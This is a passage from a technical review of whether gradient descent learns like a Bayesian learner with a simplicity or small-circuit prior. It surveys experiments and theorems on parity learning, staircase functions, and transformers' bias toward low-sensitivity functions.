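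Their explanation is that noisy labels make the posterior less concentrated. When one function's region is vastly larger than the others, the details of the training algorithm hardly affect which function it finds, but they can when the regions are similar in size. On clean MNIST data, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 20,000 images concentrated the posterior and brought gradient descent into closer agreement with Bayesian sampling.

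### Training on half a truth table

*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) makes the comparison on Boolean functions. Mingard and colleagues trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 rows of a seven-bit truth table and tested them on the other 64. For each target function, they trained networks from 1,000 random initialisations. They drew the starting weights with a standard deviation of either 1 or 8, using 8 to weaken the bias towards simple functions.

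With a standard deviation of 1, the function that training found most often was typically simpler than the target. With a standard deviation of 8, the networks typically learned functions more complex than the target and generalised much worse when the target was simple. Changing the initialisation prior therefore shifted what the networks learned in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts, which is stronger evidence than a correlation within one kind of network.

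To predict the size of the shift, they grouped functions by their Lempel-Ziv complexity K and approximated Bayes' rule as

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) · average of (1 − ε)^m.

P(K) is the probability that a random network computes a function of complexity K, and m is the number of training rows. The error ε is the share of all 128 rows on which a function differs from the target. A function with error ε fits m random rows with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. The average covers only the five functions with the lowest error at each complexity, because functions with more errors contribute little.

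They averaged the measured results over different training sets. The predictions matched the main trends for three targets, several training-set sizes and both standard deviations. Using one or 50 functions at each level, instead of five, made little difference.

The formula is only rough because (1 − ε)^m treats the training rows as independent draws. For a function that is wrong on eight of the 128 rows, it gives a 1.6 per cent probability of fitting a random half of the table, but the actual probability is 0.3 per cent. More importantly, two learners could have the same distribution over K without ever finding the same function. Mingard and colleagues also compared their small networks with exact Gaussian-process posteriors and found a close match. This supports the Bayesian picture, but again for the infinite-width learner. Lempel-Ziv complexity also isn't a count of gates.

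### Finding weights without gradients

Guess and Check samples the posterior of a finite network directly by drawing random weights until the network fits the training data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) reports that Chiang and colleagues used this and other gradient-free methods on very simple tasks, and that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, that networks generalise because good solutions occupy more of the weight space than bad ones.

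*Neural Redshift* argues that random networks that fit the data generalise because of their architecture. They still generalised with a different loss function, but not when the architecture was replaced with one designed to have no preference for simple functions.

Later studies reached different conclusions about whether random search matches gradient descent. As Pakman and colleagues recount, Peleg and Hein found that a random search method, Guess and Check, generalised worse than SGD, and attributed the earlier result to the choice of initialisation and loss normalisation. Their training sets had at most 32 examples because random search soon becomes impractical as the set grows. If networks got labels right only by chance, fitting 32 examples with two possible labels would take about four billion guesses. Yang and colleagues used methods from molecular dynamics to study larger training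 sets, and found that typical networks with low training error often generalised at least as well as those trained with SGD.

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm to find the test accuracy of typical binary-weight networks that fit every training image, then trained the same networks with a gradient method that rounds continuous weights to +1 or −1. Their smallest network gave these test accuracies on the ten-class versions of two image data sets:

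| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The gap in accuracy shrinks as the training set grows, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that the architecture matters more, relative to the optimiser, when there is more data. But the relative gap in errors grew on MNIST, where the typical random network made 1.7 times as many errors as the gradient-trained one with 30 training images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Deeper and wider versions of the network showed the same pattern.

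These results are evidence against the strict claim that gradient descent samples the posterior, at least for small training sets. Random networks that fit the data did much better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so the prior favours functions that generalise. But gradient descent favoured them more strongly in every comparison that Pakman and colleagues made.

### The volume around a trained network

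Random sampling is impractical for larger networks, so Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network and estimate the probability that random weights would land close to it. They move from the trained weights in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by a set small amount, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions to estimate the volume of the surrounding region.

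With n weights, the volume depends on the average of the nth power of the distance. When n is in the millions, a few directions with unusually large distances contribute almost all of this average, and a simple random sample will probably miss them. The estimate is then typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by using information that the Adam optimiser already stores to sample more often from directions in which the outputs change slowly.

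For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random initial weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of landing in the region. That is nearly 39 bits for each of the model's roughly 31 million weights, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. The method may still underestimate the volume, or the trained weights may lie far from typical starting values.

They also trained an image classifier normally and compared it with a "poisoned" version, whose training rewarded errors on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted the training data but generalised worse, and by the end of training it occupied a smaller volume in weight space. This is consistent with functions that generalise badly having smaller volumes. However, the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training finds functions in proportion to their volume. The estimate also covers only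 one region of weight space, and the same function may occupy many others.

Scherlis and Belrose say it is "likely false" that training real networks samples from the Bayesian posterior. They give the example of a bowl-shaped error surface, where gradient descent gathers the weights together fastest in the steepest directions, so the distribution of weights within the bowl differs from the posterior. They find it more plausible that training reaches each low-error region in proportion to its volume. If every setting of the weights in a region computes the same function, that would be enough to make P_SGD(f|S) match P(f|S), even though the distributions over weights differ.

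### Where the agreement breaks down

Mingard's thesis extends the comparison to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with a two-layer convolutional network. The trained network and the corresponding Gaussian process had similar overall accuracy, but the probabilities they gave to functions were much less correlated than on MNIST. The Gaussian process misclassified each of two test images about 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for the trained network. If errors are independent, the difference on these two images alone makes any function that labels both correctly about 14 times as probable under training as under the Gaussian process.

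Mingard's explanation is feature learning, meaning that training changes the hidden layers as well as how the output combines them. In another experiment in the thesis, a five-layer convolutional network with random, frozen hidden layers needed about 1,000 neurons in its last hidden layer to fit MNIST, while 20 were enough when every layer was trained as usual.

The agreement can also fail without feature learning. For tanh networks with large initial weights, individual samples from the Gaussian process misclassified 41 per cent of MNIST test images, while trained networks misclassified about 10 per cent. The average of those samples also had an error of about 10 per cent. The trained networks had learned something like the posterior's average prediction, with much less random variation than individual samples.

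These failures don't settle whether gradient descent matches the posterior of a finite network. A finite Bayesian network can learn features and the Gaussian process can't, so the differences on CIFAR-10 might come partly from the infinite-width approximation. Wenzel and colleagues (2020) used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate the posteriors of finite networks. Mingard and colleagues note that these approximate posteriors differed from SGD more than the Gaussian process did, and the Bayesian networks predicted worse.

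But Monte Carlo methods usually change the weights a little at a time. Hänni suspects that on a network of practical size, such a method would stay near the first good solution it found for as long as anyone could feasibly run it. It would then resemble SGD more than true Bayesian learning, so comparing it with SGD would be inconclusive whether or not the two agreed.

### The objection that gradient descent needs a route

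Hänni and Vaintrob expect gradient descent and Bayesian sampling to differ more on harder problems. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it needs a route from an ordinary random network to the final algorithm, with partial solutions that reduce the error along the way. Vaintrob thinks training favours efficient solutions close to what the network already does, rather than the most efficient solution overall. He expects trained networks to be more modular than the solutions Bayesian sampling would favour.

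The agreement in very wide networks is compatible with this objection. When only the output layer needs to change, the error surface is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent can follow it downhill to a solution from any starting point, and searching locally is no disadvantage. The objection applies to tasks such as ten-bit parity, where the hidden layers must develop intermediate steps.

In random-search experiments, Pakman and colleagues found that networks trained by gradient descent generalised better than random networks that fit the same data. This would be unexpected if gradient descent were simply a worse search that missed good solutions. Local search therefore differed from conditioning in these experiments, as Hänni and Vaintrob argue, but the difference improved generalisation. On MNIST with noisy labels, the difference made generalisation worse.

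More data doesn't always make gradient descent and Bayesian sampling agree more closely. Mingard compared a Gaussian process with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on increasingly large samples of CIFAR-10. At first, the test error of both fell at similar rates. Somewhere between 1,000 and 5,000 training images, the trained network began to rely on a small set of learned features, and around then its error began to fall faster than the Gaussian process's. It isn't known whether feature learning caused the change. On MNIST, which is easier, a larger training set had made the two methods' function probabilities agree more closely. The MNIST results are therefore a poor guide to tasks that fixed random features can't solve efficiently, including many functions with small circuits.

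## Why can gradient descent miss a small circuit such as parity?

Gradient descent on an ordinary network has practically no chance of learning the parity of ten unknown bits out of 1,000, because it uses the training data only through averages, and these contain almost no information about which ten bits matter. A Bayesian learner with a circuit prior would make few mistakes while learning the same function.

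### How little the gradient depends on the target

With bits again written as +1 and −1, so that parities are products, let h(x) be the target parity and p(x) the network's output on input x. With squared error, the gradient for a single weight w is proportional to

E[p(x)·g(x)] − E[h(x)·g(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs and g(x) is the rate at which the output on x changes with w. Only E[h(x)·g(x)], the correlation between the parity and g, depends on the target.

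Two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. This limits how many of them g can correlate with. The squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to the average of g(x)², so a typical squared correlation is only 1/2^n of that average. If we add this up over all the weights, and let G² be the total of the averages of g(x)², then

variance of the gradient across the possible targets ≤ G²/2^n.

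Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this bound for squared error and common classification losses, whatever the network's architecture. For n = 30, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most 1/32,768 of G. Estimating the gradient from B random examples adds an error of about G/√B, which is larger than that part unless each batch has at least about a billion examples. In their experiments, a network with 300 hidden neurons did no better than chance on random parities of 30 bits after a reasonable training time.

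Solving linear equations modulo 2 avoids this problem because it combines individual examples exactly instead of averaging them.

### The statistical-query bound

Michael Kearns proved a more general limit in 1998. In his statistical-query model, a learner can ask for the average of any function of the input and its label, and the answer has a small error. Gradient descent on the full data distribution fits this model because each gradient is such an average. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by Kearns's theorem, gradient descent can't learn all parities in a number of steps polynomial in n.

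*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, by Barak, Edelman and colleagues, states that if a parity depends on only k of the n bits, the number of queries must grow roughly like n^k. For four bits out of 30, n^k is 810,000. There are only 27,405 possible parities in that case, so about 15 examples contain enough information to identify the right one.

The theorem guarantees only that each algorithm fails on some parity, not on every one. For ordinary networks, symmetry mostly removes this limitation. If a network's starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, reordering the input bits makes no difference on average, so all k-bit parities are equally hard for the network to learn. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (Abbe and Boix-Adserà, 2022) uses this symmetry to show that the functions a fully connected network can efficiently learn to predict better than chance are those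 that correlate noticeably with the parity of a few bits or of nearly all the bits. Extra depth doesn't enlarge this set.

The symmetry argument can't show that the parity of all n bits is hard to learn, because there is only one such function. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that the number of training steps needed grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity. Their proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution, trained with slightly noisy gradients and a simplified loss. However, if the starting weights have a standard deviation of 1, the theorem's constants limit it to parities of several hundred bits or more, so it doesn't explain failures at 30 bits.

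Whether gradient descent learns parity also depends on how the starting weights are chosen. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a ReLU network can learn the parity of all n bits in polynomial time if each starting weight in the hidden layer is either +1 or −1. Flipping an input bit then changes a neuron's weighted sum by exactly 2, so the sum determines the parity. If the starting weights are drawn from a bell curve instead, a network of the same design needs exponential time, even though the function and its smallest circuit have not changed.

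### How networks learn the parity of a few bits

Gradient descent can learn parities of very few bits. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network, including ReLU networks and transformers, on parities of k bits out of n, where k was two, three or four and n was 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, at least a fifth of the runs in each setting reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps needed grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, though the exponent was higher for larger n.

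In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose suddenly. The network does not seem to have found the answer by random search, because a random search sometimes succeeds early and none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended much more on the starting weights than on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues explain the success with a single ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. To keep the algebra simple, they use a loss that rewards correlation between the output and the label. The gradient for the weight on bit i is then, apart from its sign, the average of

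h(x) · x_i · [the neuron is active].

If bit i belongs to the parity, multiplying h(x) by x_i cancels that bit and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise, it produces a parity of k + 1 bits. The neuron is active when most of the inputs are +1, and this majority rule correlates more strongly with the smaller parity. The weights on the parity's bits therefore have larger gradients than the other weights.

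For a parity of four bits out of 31, the gradient is about 0.0025 for a relevant weight and 0.0003 for an irrelevant one. Distinguishing the larger value from sampling noise takes about 80,000 examples. During training, the weights on the relevant bits grow steadily, but this hardly affects the loss until the network can nearly compute the whole parity. Barak and colleagues call this hidden progress. They proved that in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums together, the error stays above 49 per cent for almost all of the training time when k is at least three and the number of input bits, n, is large.

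Later work has narrowed the gap between these experiments and theory. Abbe and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that a two-layer network can learn k-bit parities of n input bits from about n^(k−1) examples, which matches the statistical-query limit. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) shows that extra width can replace training time, because one gradient is enough to identify any k-bit parity if the network has about n^(k−1) parameters. For a parity of ten bits out of 1,000, however, that means about 10^27 examples in the first result and about 10^27 parameters in the second.

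Other known methods also struggle with parity when some of the labels are wrong. Even a little noise makes the usual method of solving linear equations fail, and *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm learns noisy k-bit parities in time n^(o(k)), where the exponent grows more slowly than k.

### A solution that training can't reach

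Nye and Saxe (2018), in *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, tested whether depth helps a network learn parity. They set the weights of a deep network by hand so that it computed parity with a tree of XOR gates, then added random noise to the weights and trained the network on 100,000 batches of 1,000 examples. The network recovered parity only if the noise was small. The results were similar for 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits. Even when they fixed the connections of the XOR tree and trained only their weights, training failed from typical random starting values.

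They also trained deep linear networks on the Fourier transform, which a fast algorithm computes with about n log n multiplications instead of n². Networks that started far from the fast algorithm didn't find it, even with a penalty that encouraged fewer connections. This is weaker evidence against the circuit-prior hypothesis, because the hypothesis is about which function a network learns, not how efficiently the network computes it.

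Furman and colleagues show that training on parity can fail without getting stuck in a poor local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error. They study tree tensor networks, a simplified model that can represent a tree of Boolean gates and is as hard to train on parity as an ordinary network. They prove that, for any target the network can represent, every local minimum has zero error, provided that no smaller weights compute the same function.

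They find that the loss is nearly flat around one point where the network does not yet distinguish odd from even inputs. Moving the weights a small distance r from that point lowers the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1), where n is the number of input bits. With 32 bits, a move of 0.1 lowers it by at most a constant times 10^(−17). A downhill path exists, but its slope is too slight for gradient descent to follow in a reasonable time.

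### Gates that correlate with the answer

Many circuits don't have this problem because their parts are useful before the whole circuit is in place. An AND gate's output agrees with each of its inputs three times out of four, so either input alone helps to predict it. An XOR gate's output agrees with each input exactly half the time, which is no better than chance.

*Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) shows that even a tiny correlation between each relevant bit and the parity can be enough to guide training. They trained a two-layer network on the parity of five bits out of 128, changing only the distribution of the inputs. When each bit was equally likely to be +1 or −1, the network didn't learn. When each bit was +1 with probability 0.6, it reached perfect accuracy. Each bit then averages 0.2. Multiplying a relevant bit by the parity leaves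 the product of the other four relevant bits, which averages 0.2^4, or 0.0016, instead of zero.

The circuit has four XOR gates with either set of inputs, so we can't predict from circuit size alone which functions gradient descent will learn. A Bayesian learner with a circuit prior would succeed in both cases.

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz also prove a positive result for tree-shaped circuits. They replace each gate with a small network and train one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the inputs and training each network to predict the final label. If the true gate's output correlates strongly enough with the label, the small network learns to separate the inputs for which the gate outputs +1 from those for which it outputs −1. If the correlation is zero, the small network's output becomes constant, and the layers above cannot recover the lost information.

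For every tree of AND and OR gates, with or without negated outputs, one can construct a distribution of inputs on which this method finds the circuit in polynomial time. But the network is given the same wiring as the target circuit, so the theorem doesn't show that an ordinary network would learn that wiring.

### Learning a circuit one step at a time

A target can also supply the missing guidance itself. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two targets on inputs of 30 bits. One was the parity of ten bits, x₁x₂…x₁₀. The other was a sum that also includes the shorter parities:

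x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀.

With the same five-layer network and settings, training reduced the error on the sum almost to zero but made no progress on the single parity. The network learned the terms of the sum in order of length. Once it has learned x₁x₂, it needs only one more factor to learn x₁x₂x₃, so it never has to find ten bits at once.

The obvious circuit for the sum computes the same nine XORs as the single parity and then adds up the results. In this case gradient descent finds the target with the larger circuit far easier, the reverse of the order that a circuit prior would give. (The sum isn't a Boolean function, so this comparison extends the hypothesis a little.)

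Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for trees. Their target adds up the products of pairs of bits, blocks of four, blocks of eight and so on, up to the product of all n bits. A network with about log2(n) layers, trained one layer at a time, learns this target in polynomial time. With 1,024 bits, there are 523,776 possible pairs at the bottom of the tree and fewer at each higher level, compared with 2^1024 subsets of the bits. At least with smooth activation functions, networks of fixed depth can't even approximate the target unless they are extremely wide or have very large weights.

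Vaintrob describes an experimental version in the discussion of *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*. The network has a separate output for every XOR in a binary tree, rather than just one for the final parity. For four bits, the outputs are the parities of the first pair, the second pair and all four bits. Kernel methods provably need exponential time or data for this task, but he reports that ordinary training works, so far on up to 16 bits. On 16 bits, the network first learned the parities of four and eight bits in its early layers and then combined them. On eight bits, the first layer already showed some sign of the final parity.

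The 16-bit version has 15 outputs, but its smallest circuit is no larger than the circuit for the final parity alone, since the same tree of 15 XOR gates computes them all. Unlike training on the final parity alone, this version provides a separate training signal for each gate, so whoever prepares the training data must already know the intermediate steps.

Intermediate labels also help when the inputs are images. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k images, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. Networks that also received each line's slope as a training label learned much faster than those that received only the parity, which made no progress for larger k. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* makes a related point about chains of parities, in which each answer depends on the one before.

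In this 2025 paper, revealing the previous answer turns a three-bit parity into a two-bit one, which a network should be able to learn from far fewer examples.

### The low-hanging fruit prior

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape* proposes an alternative to the circuit prior. It describes gradient descent as a greedy search that repeatedly adds whichever small circuit reduces the loss most for its complexity, building on the circuits it has already learned. On this view, training favours collections of simple parts that each reduce the loss on their own, even if a single indivisible algorithm would be simpler overall.

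For example, suppose one solution has two independent parts that each require ten correct binary choices, and another has a single part that requires 15. A prior that halves a solution's probability for each choice makes the 15-choice solution 32 times as likely as the 20-choice one. But a greedy search that can detect when either ten-choice part is correct needs at most about 2 × 2^10 = 2,048 guesses to find both, compared with 2^15 = 32,768 for the 15-choice solution. The greedy search therefore favours the 20-choice solution, even though it is more complex overall.

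In one of the post's two experiments, each image combined a handwritten digit with a pattern that had the same label, so a network could classify the images using either feature. The network learned both at similar rates. Moving the weights in a suitable direction disabled one feature and left the other working, but it raised the loss, because each feature helped with images that were hard to classify using the other.

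In the other experiment, a transformer learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number, using several redundant circuits. These circuits formed one after another, as the greedy account predicts, but often two or three appeared almost together. The post acknowledges that this fits the account less well, since a purely greedy search should rarely find several at once.

The clearest test between the two priors would use a task with both a simple, indivisible solution and a more complex one made of useful parts. Neither experiment uses such a task. In the digit experiment, the two features were roughly equally complex, and learning both is compatible with several kinds of simplicity bias. The staircase experiment is better evidence for the greedy account, but it compares two targets rather than two solutions to the same task.

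### Can the right starting weights solve the problem?

One theorem seems to contradict all these failures. Abbe and Sandon prove in *On the universality of deep learning* that if some algorithm can learn a class of functions in polynomial time, SGD can learn it with almost the same accuracy on a suitable network of polynomial size. This includes parities, for which a network with about n² connections and about log n layers is enough.

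The proof constructs a network in which some of the starting weights implement the steps of the chosen learning algorithm and others serve as memory. Each SGD update uses a single example and changes the memory weights to record that example or advance the computation. The network can learn parities by carrying out the usual method for solving linear equations. The starting weights depend on the algorithm that the network is to imitate, but not on the target or the data.

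The construction works only if SGD processes one example, or a few, at a time. A single example's gradient can contain the exact input and label, but averaging over a large batch removes this detail. Abbe and Sandon prove that with large enough batches, or with exact gradients over the whole distribution, the method is no longer universal and parities become hard to learn again.

This doesn't show that the circuit-prior hypothesis holds for ordinary networks. The same construction could imitate a learner that favours small circuits, short DNFs or almost anything else that it can compute efficiently, so the bias comes from the engineered weights, not from gradient descent. An earlier version of the work, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), calls the initialisation "unpractical". Random starting weights would almost never contain such a computer. When *Poly-time universality and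 limitations of deep learning* (2020) trained a randomly initialised network on images with parity labels, the network fitted the training set but did no better than guessing on new images.

### A narrower claim

The hypothesis that gradient descent favours functions with small circuits is therefore too broad. A more defensible version is that it favours small circuits it can reach through partial solutions that already lower the loss. Networks can sometimes learn a function without such partial solutions, as they do for parities of two to four bits, but each further bit multiplies the training required by roughly n.

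A function's circuit size depends only on its truth table and the allowed gates. Whether gradient descent can find the circuit also depends on the starting weights, how often each input occurs, and whether learning the intermediate steps lowers the training loss.

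## Could another kind of simplicity explain the same results?

Functions with small circuits are usually simple in other ways too, so networks could appear to favour small circuits when they actually favour another kind of simplicity. Some overlap is unavoidable because a circuit with s two-input gates can read at most s + 1 input bits, so a function with a very small circuit ignores most of a long input. To find out which property matters, we need functions that are simple by one measure but not by another.

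### Four rival measures

Researchers have mostly used four other measures to describe what networks favour:

- Imbalance is how far the number of ones in the truth table is from half. Tables that are nearly all zeros or nearly all ones count as simple.
- Lempel-Ziv complexity is the number of pieces into which the truth table splits when each piece must be new.
- Total influence, or average sensitivity, is the average number of input bits whose flipping changes the output.
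- Fourier degree is the number of bits in the largest parity when the function is written as a weighted sum of parities.

The table gives all four for some functions of four bits, along with the number of gates each function needs if a gate can compute any function of two bits.

| Function | Ones in 16 rows | Lempel-Ziv pieces | Total influence | Fourier degree | Gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
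| x₁ | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| All four bits are 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| If x₁ then x₂ else x₃ | 8 | 6 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| At least two of x₁, x₂, x₃ are 1 | 8 | 5 | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| Parity of all four bits | 8 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

The function "if x₁ then x₂ else x₃" is called a multiplexer. It is useful to compare with four-input parity because both are balanced and both need three gates. Flipping x₁ changes the multiplexer's output when x₂ and x₃ differ, which is half the time. Flipping x₂ changes it only when x₁ is 1, and flipping x₃ only when x₁ is 0. Each input therefore has influence 0.5, and the total influence is 1.5. Flipping any input of parity always changes the output, so its total influence is 4.

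A circuit prior gives parity and the multiplexer similar probabilities. There are 60 three-gate circuits for parity and 24 for the multiplexer, so the simplicity-weighted prior makes parity about 2.5 times as likely if we ignore larger circuits. A bias towards low influence or low degree would favour the multiplexer instead.

Influence and circuit size can differ far more than this. For example, a function of 20 bits might return the first bit, except when bits 2 to 6 are all 1, in which case it returns the value of a randomly chosen function of the other 14 bits. Its total influence is only about 1.3, but it needs more than 290 gates for nearly every choice of the random function.

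Some of the rivals are closely related to each other. If we write 0 as +1 and 1 as −1, the multiplexer is

½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₃.

The total influence is the sum of the squared coefficients, each multiplied by the number of bits in its term, which here is ¼(1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 1.5. A function with low total influence therefore has most of its squared weight on small parities, even if its degree is high. For example, the function "all four bits are 1" has degree 4, but only 1/64 of its squared weight is on the four-bit parity.

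Lempel-Ziv complexity, however, depends on the order of the rows. If the unused bit x₄ comes first in the ordering instead of last, the multiplexer has five pieces instead of six.

### Transformers and total influence

Most of the evidence for total influence comes from transformers, the networks behind current language models. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared them with LSTMs, which read the input one bit at a time. With random weights drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers mostly computed functions with very low influence, and the LSTMs did so much less often. With the smaller starting weights that engineers normally use, both computed functions with low influence, though the transformers' functions still had lower influence than the LSTMs'.

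They also looked for five-bit parity among 10 million random LSTMs and 10 million random transformers. About 1 in 30,000 LSTMs computed it, compared with the 1 in 4.3 billion expected if all five-bit functions were equally likely. None of the transformers did. Five-bit parity needs four gates whichever network computes it, so circuit size can't explain the difference.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained transformers and LSTMs on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. The influence of the learned functions rose during training, and by the time the networks fitted every label, the transformers' functions again had much lower influence than the LSTMs'.

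They then trained networks on 30,000 examples of two parities of 40-bit strings, one using all 40 bits and the other only four. Transformers learned the four-bit parity and struggled with the full one, as a preference for either low influence or small circuits would predict. LSTMs easily learned the full parity, which needs 39 gates and has an influence of 40, but did no better than chance on the four-bit one, which needs three gates and has an influence of 4. Neither measure explains the LSTMs' results. A more likely reason is that a machine reading bits in order needs only two states to compute the full parity, but more to compute the four-bit one, because it must also keep track of its position to pick out the right bits.

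Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, offer a mechanism for the transformers' bias. When the input is long, each bit normally has only a small effect on a transformer's output. Layer normalisation, which divides a layer's signals by their spread, can amplify that effect if the spread is tiny, but then a slight change to the weights alters the spread and therefore the output. They prove that for a sufficiently wide transformer that computes parity on long inputs, even tiny random changes to the weights cause a mean squared change in the output of about 1, the same as if every output of +1 or −1 were replaced with 0.

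The weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated, and random weights or gradient descent will probably miss them. In experiments with inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the transformers that Hahn and Rofin trained on parity became more fragile as the inputs got longer. Those trained on majority were far less fragile, and their fragility changed little with input length, even though majority always needs more gates than parity. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found that low sensitivity also goes with less fragile solutions for functions that aren't Boolean.

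Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 rows of random ten-bit functions and recorded their predictions for all 1,024 rows. The learned functions had lower influence than the originals, especially with fewer training rows. This doesn't show whether training favours low influence or small circuits. Nearly all random functions also need large circuits, so the learned functions may have been simpler by both measures, and Hahn and Rofin did not count gates.

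Average influence doesn't show how many inputs keep the same output whichever single bit is flipped. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) count these inputs in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*. They prove that almost every setting of a transformer's weights gives many of them once inputs are long enough. A uniformly random function has only one on average. Parity has none, and neither does "the first bit is 1", even though its influence is only 1 and its circuit needs no gates. Almost every transformer therefore fails to compute either function reliably on very long inputs.

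As with parity, every input to the multiplexer has a bit whose flip changes the output, namely whichever of x₂ and x₃ is selected. The three-bit majority lacks this property, because no single flip changes its output when all three bits agree. The theorem therefore rules out the multiplexer on long inputs but not the three-bit majority, although the two have the same total influence and the majority needs one more gate.

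However, the inputs may have to be very long. For a transformer with six layers and 512 numbers per position, the theorem's minimum exceeds the number of possible inputs unless the inputs are over 300 bits long. At moderate lengths, Kövér and colleagues found that trained transformers reliably learned "the first bit is 1" and majority, but not parity. If XOR gates are allowed, parity has a smaller circuit than majority, so circuit size wrongly predicts that parity is easier to learn.

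*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that the bias towards low-influence functions makes transformers miss the true function when the input bits are noisy. There is also no agreement on how best to measure this bias. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) proposes replacing average sensitivity with noise stability.

### Noise stability and low degree

Noise stability measures how well a function's output withstands random errors in its input bits. It is the average product of the outputs, written as +1 or −1, before and after each input bit is flipped independently with probability δ. With δ = 0.1, it is 0.72 for the multiplexer and 0.41 for four-bit parity. Noise stability is closely related to degree. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) quotes a standard result which implies that if noise with δ = 0.1 changes the output only 2 per cent of the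 time, at most 6 per cent of the function's squared weight is on parities of more than ten bits.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, prove that gradient descent can't learn very unstable functions. Their theorem covers fully connected networks trained with large batches and slightly noisy gradients, on balanced functions padded with as many irrelevant bits as relevant ones. Apart from constants set by the training procedure,

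error ≥ 1/2 − (training steps) × √(connections) × (stability)^(1/4),

where an error of 1/2 is no better than chance. With δ close to 1/4, the parity of 200 bits has a stability of about 2^(−200), so the last factor is about 10^(−15) and no realistic amount of training helps. The majority of many bits has a stability of about 1/3, so the theorem places no real limit on learning it, even though it needs more gates.

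The theorem holds in only one direction. For example, the parity of ten bits out of 1,000 has a stability of about 0.001, which hardly affects the bound, but gradient descent has practically no chance of learning this parity.

Abbe and colleagues tested how networks handle inputs unlike any in training by fixing one input bit at +1 during training and then letting it vary. An ordinary multi-layer network and a transformer both mostly ignored that bit, as a bias towards low-degree functions predicts. An MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information across positions and within them, ignored it less consistently.

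A preference for small circuits would lead to the same result. If a circuit that fits the data uses the fixed bit, replacing that bit with a constant gives a smaller circuit that fits equally well. In an example from Abbe and colleagues, x₂ is always +1 in training. They suggest that a preference for short descriptions might still recover the function "x₃ times x₂ if x₁ is +1, and x₃ times x₄ otherwise". But that function needs four gates, while the low-degree alternative that ignores x₂ needs only two. Experiments that fix one bit therefore can't distinguish a preference for low degree from a preference for small circuits.

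Training can favour functions of low degree, which is another kind of simplicity. In one experiment, *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2023) trained transformers to compute the product x₀x₁ from 15-bit inputs, leaving out every input where both x₀ and x₁ were −1. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data is x₀ + x₁ − 1, which gives −3 on the missing inputs instead of the correct +1. Averaged over ten runs, the function the transformers learned was very close to this one.

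If we keep only the sign of the output, and again read +1 as 0 and −1 as 1, the transformers learned an OR gate instead of an XOR gate. A circuit prior that allows XOR gates favours neither function, because each needs one gate. A prior that allows only AND and OR gates, with free negation, correctly predicts OR, because XOR needs three gates. The training used squared error on numerical outputs, which makes a simple sum an especially natural solution, so training with a classification loss might give a different result.

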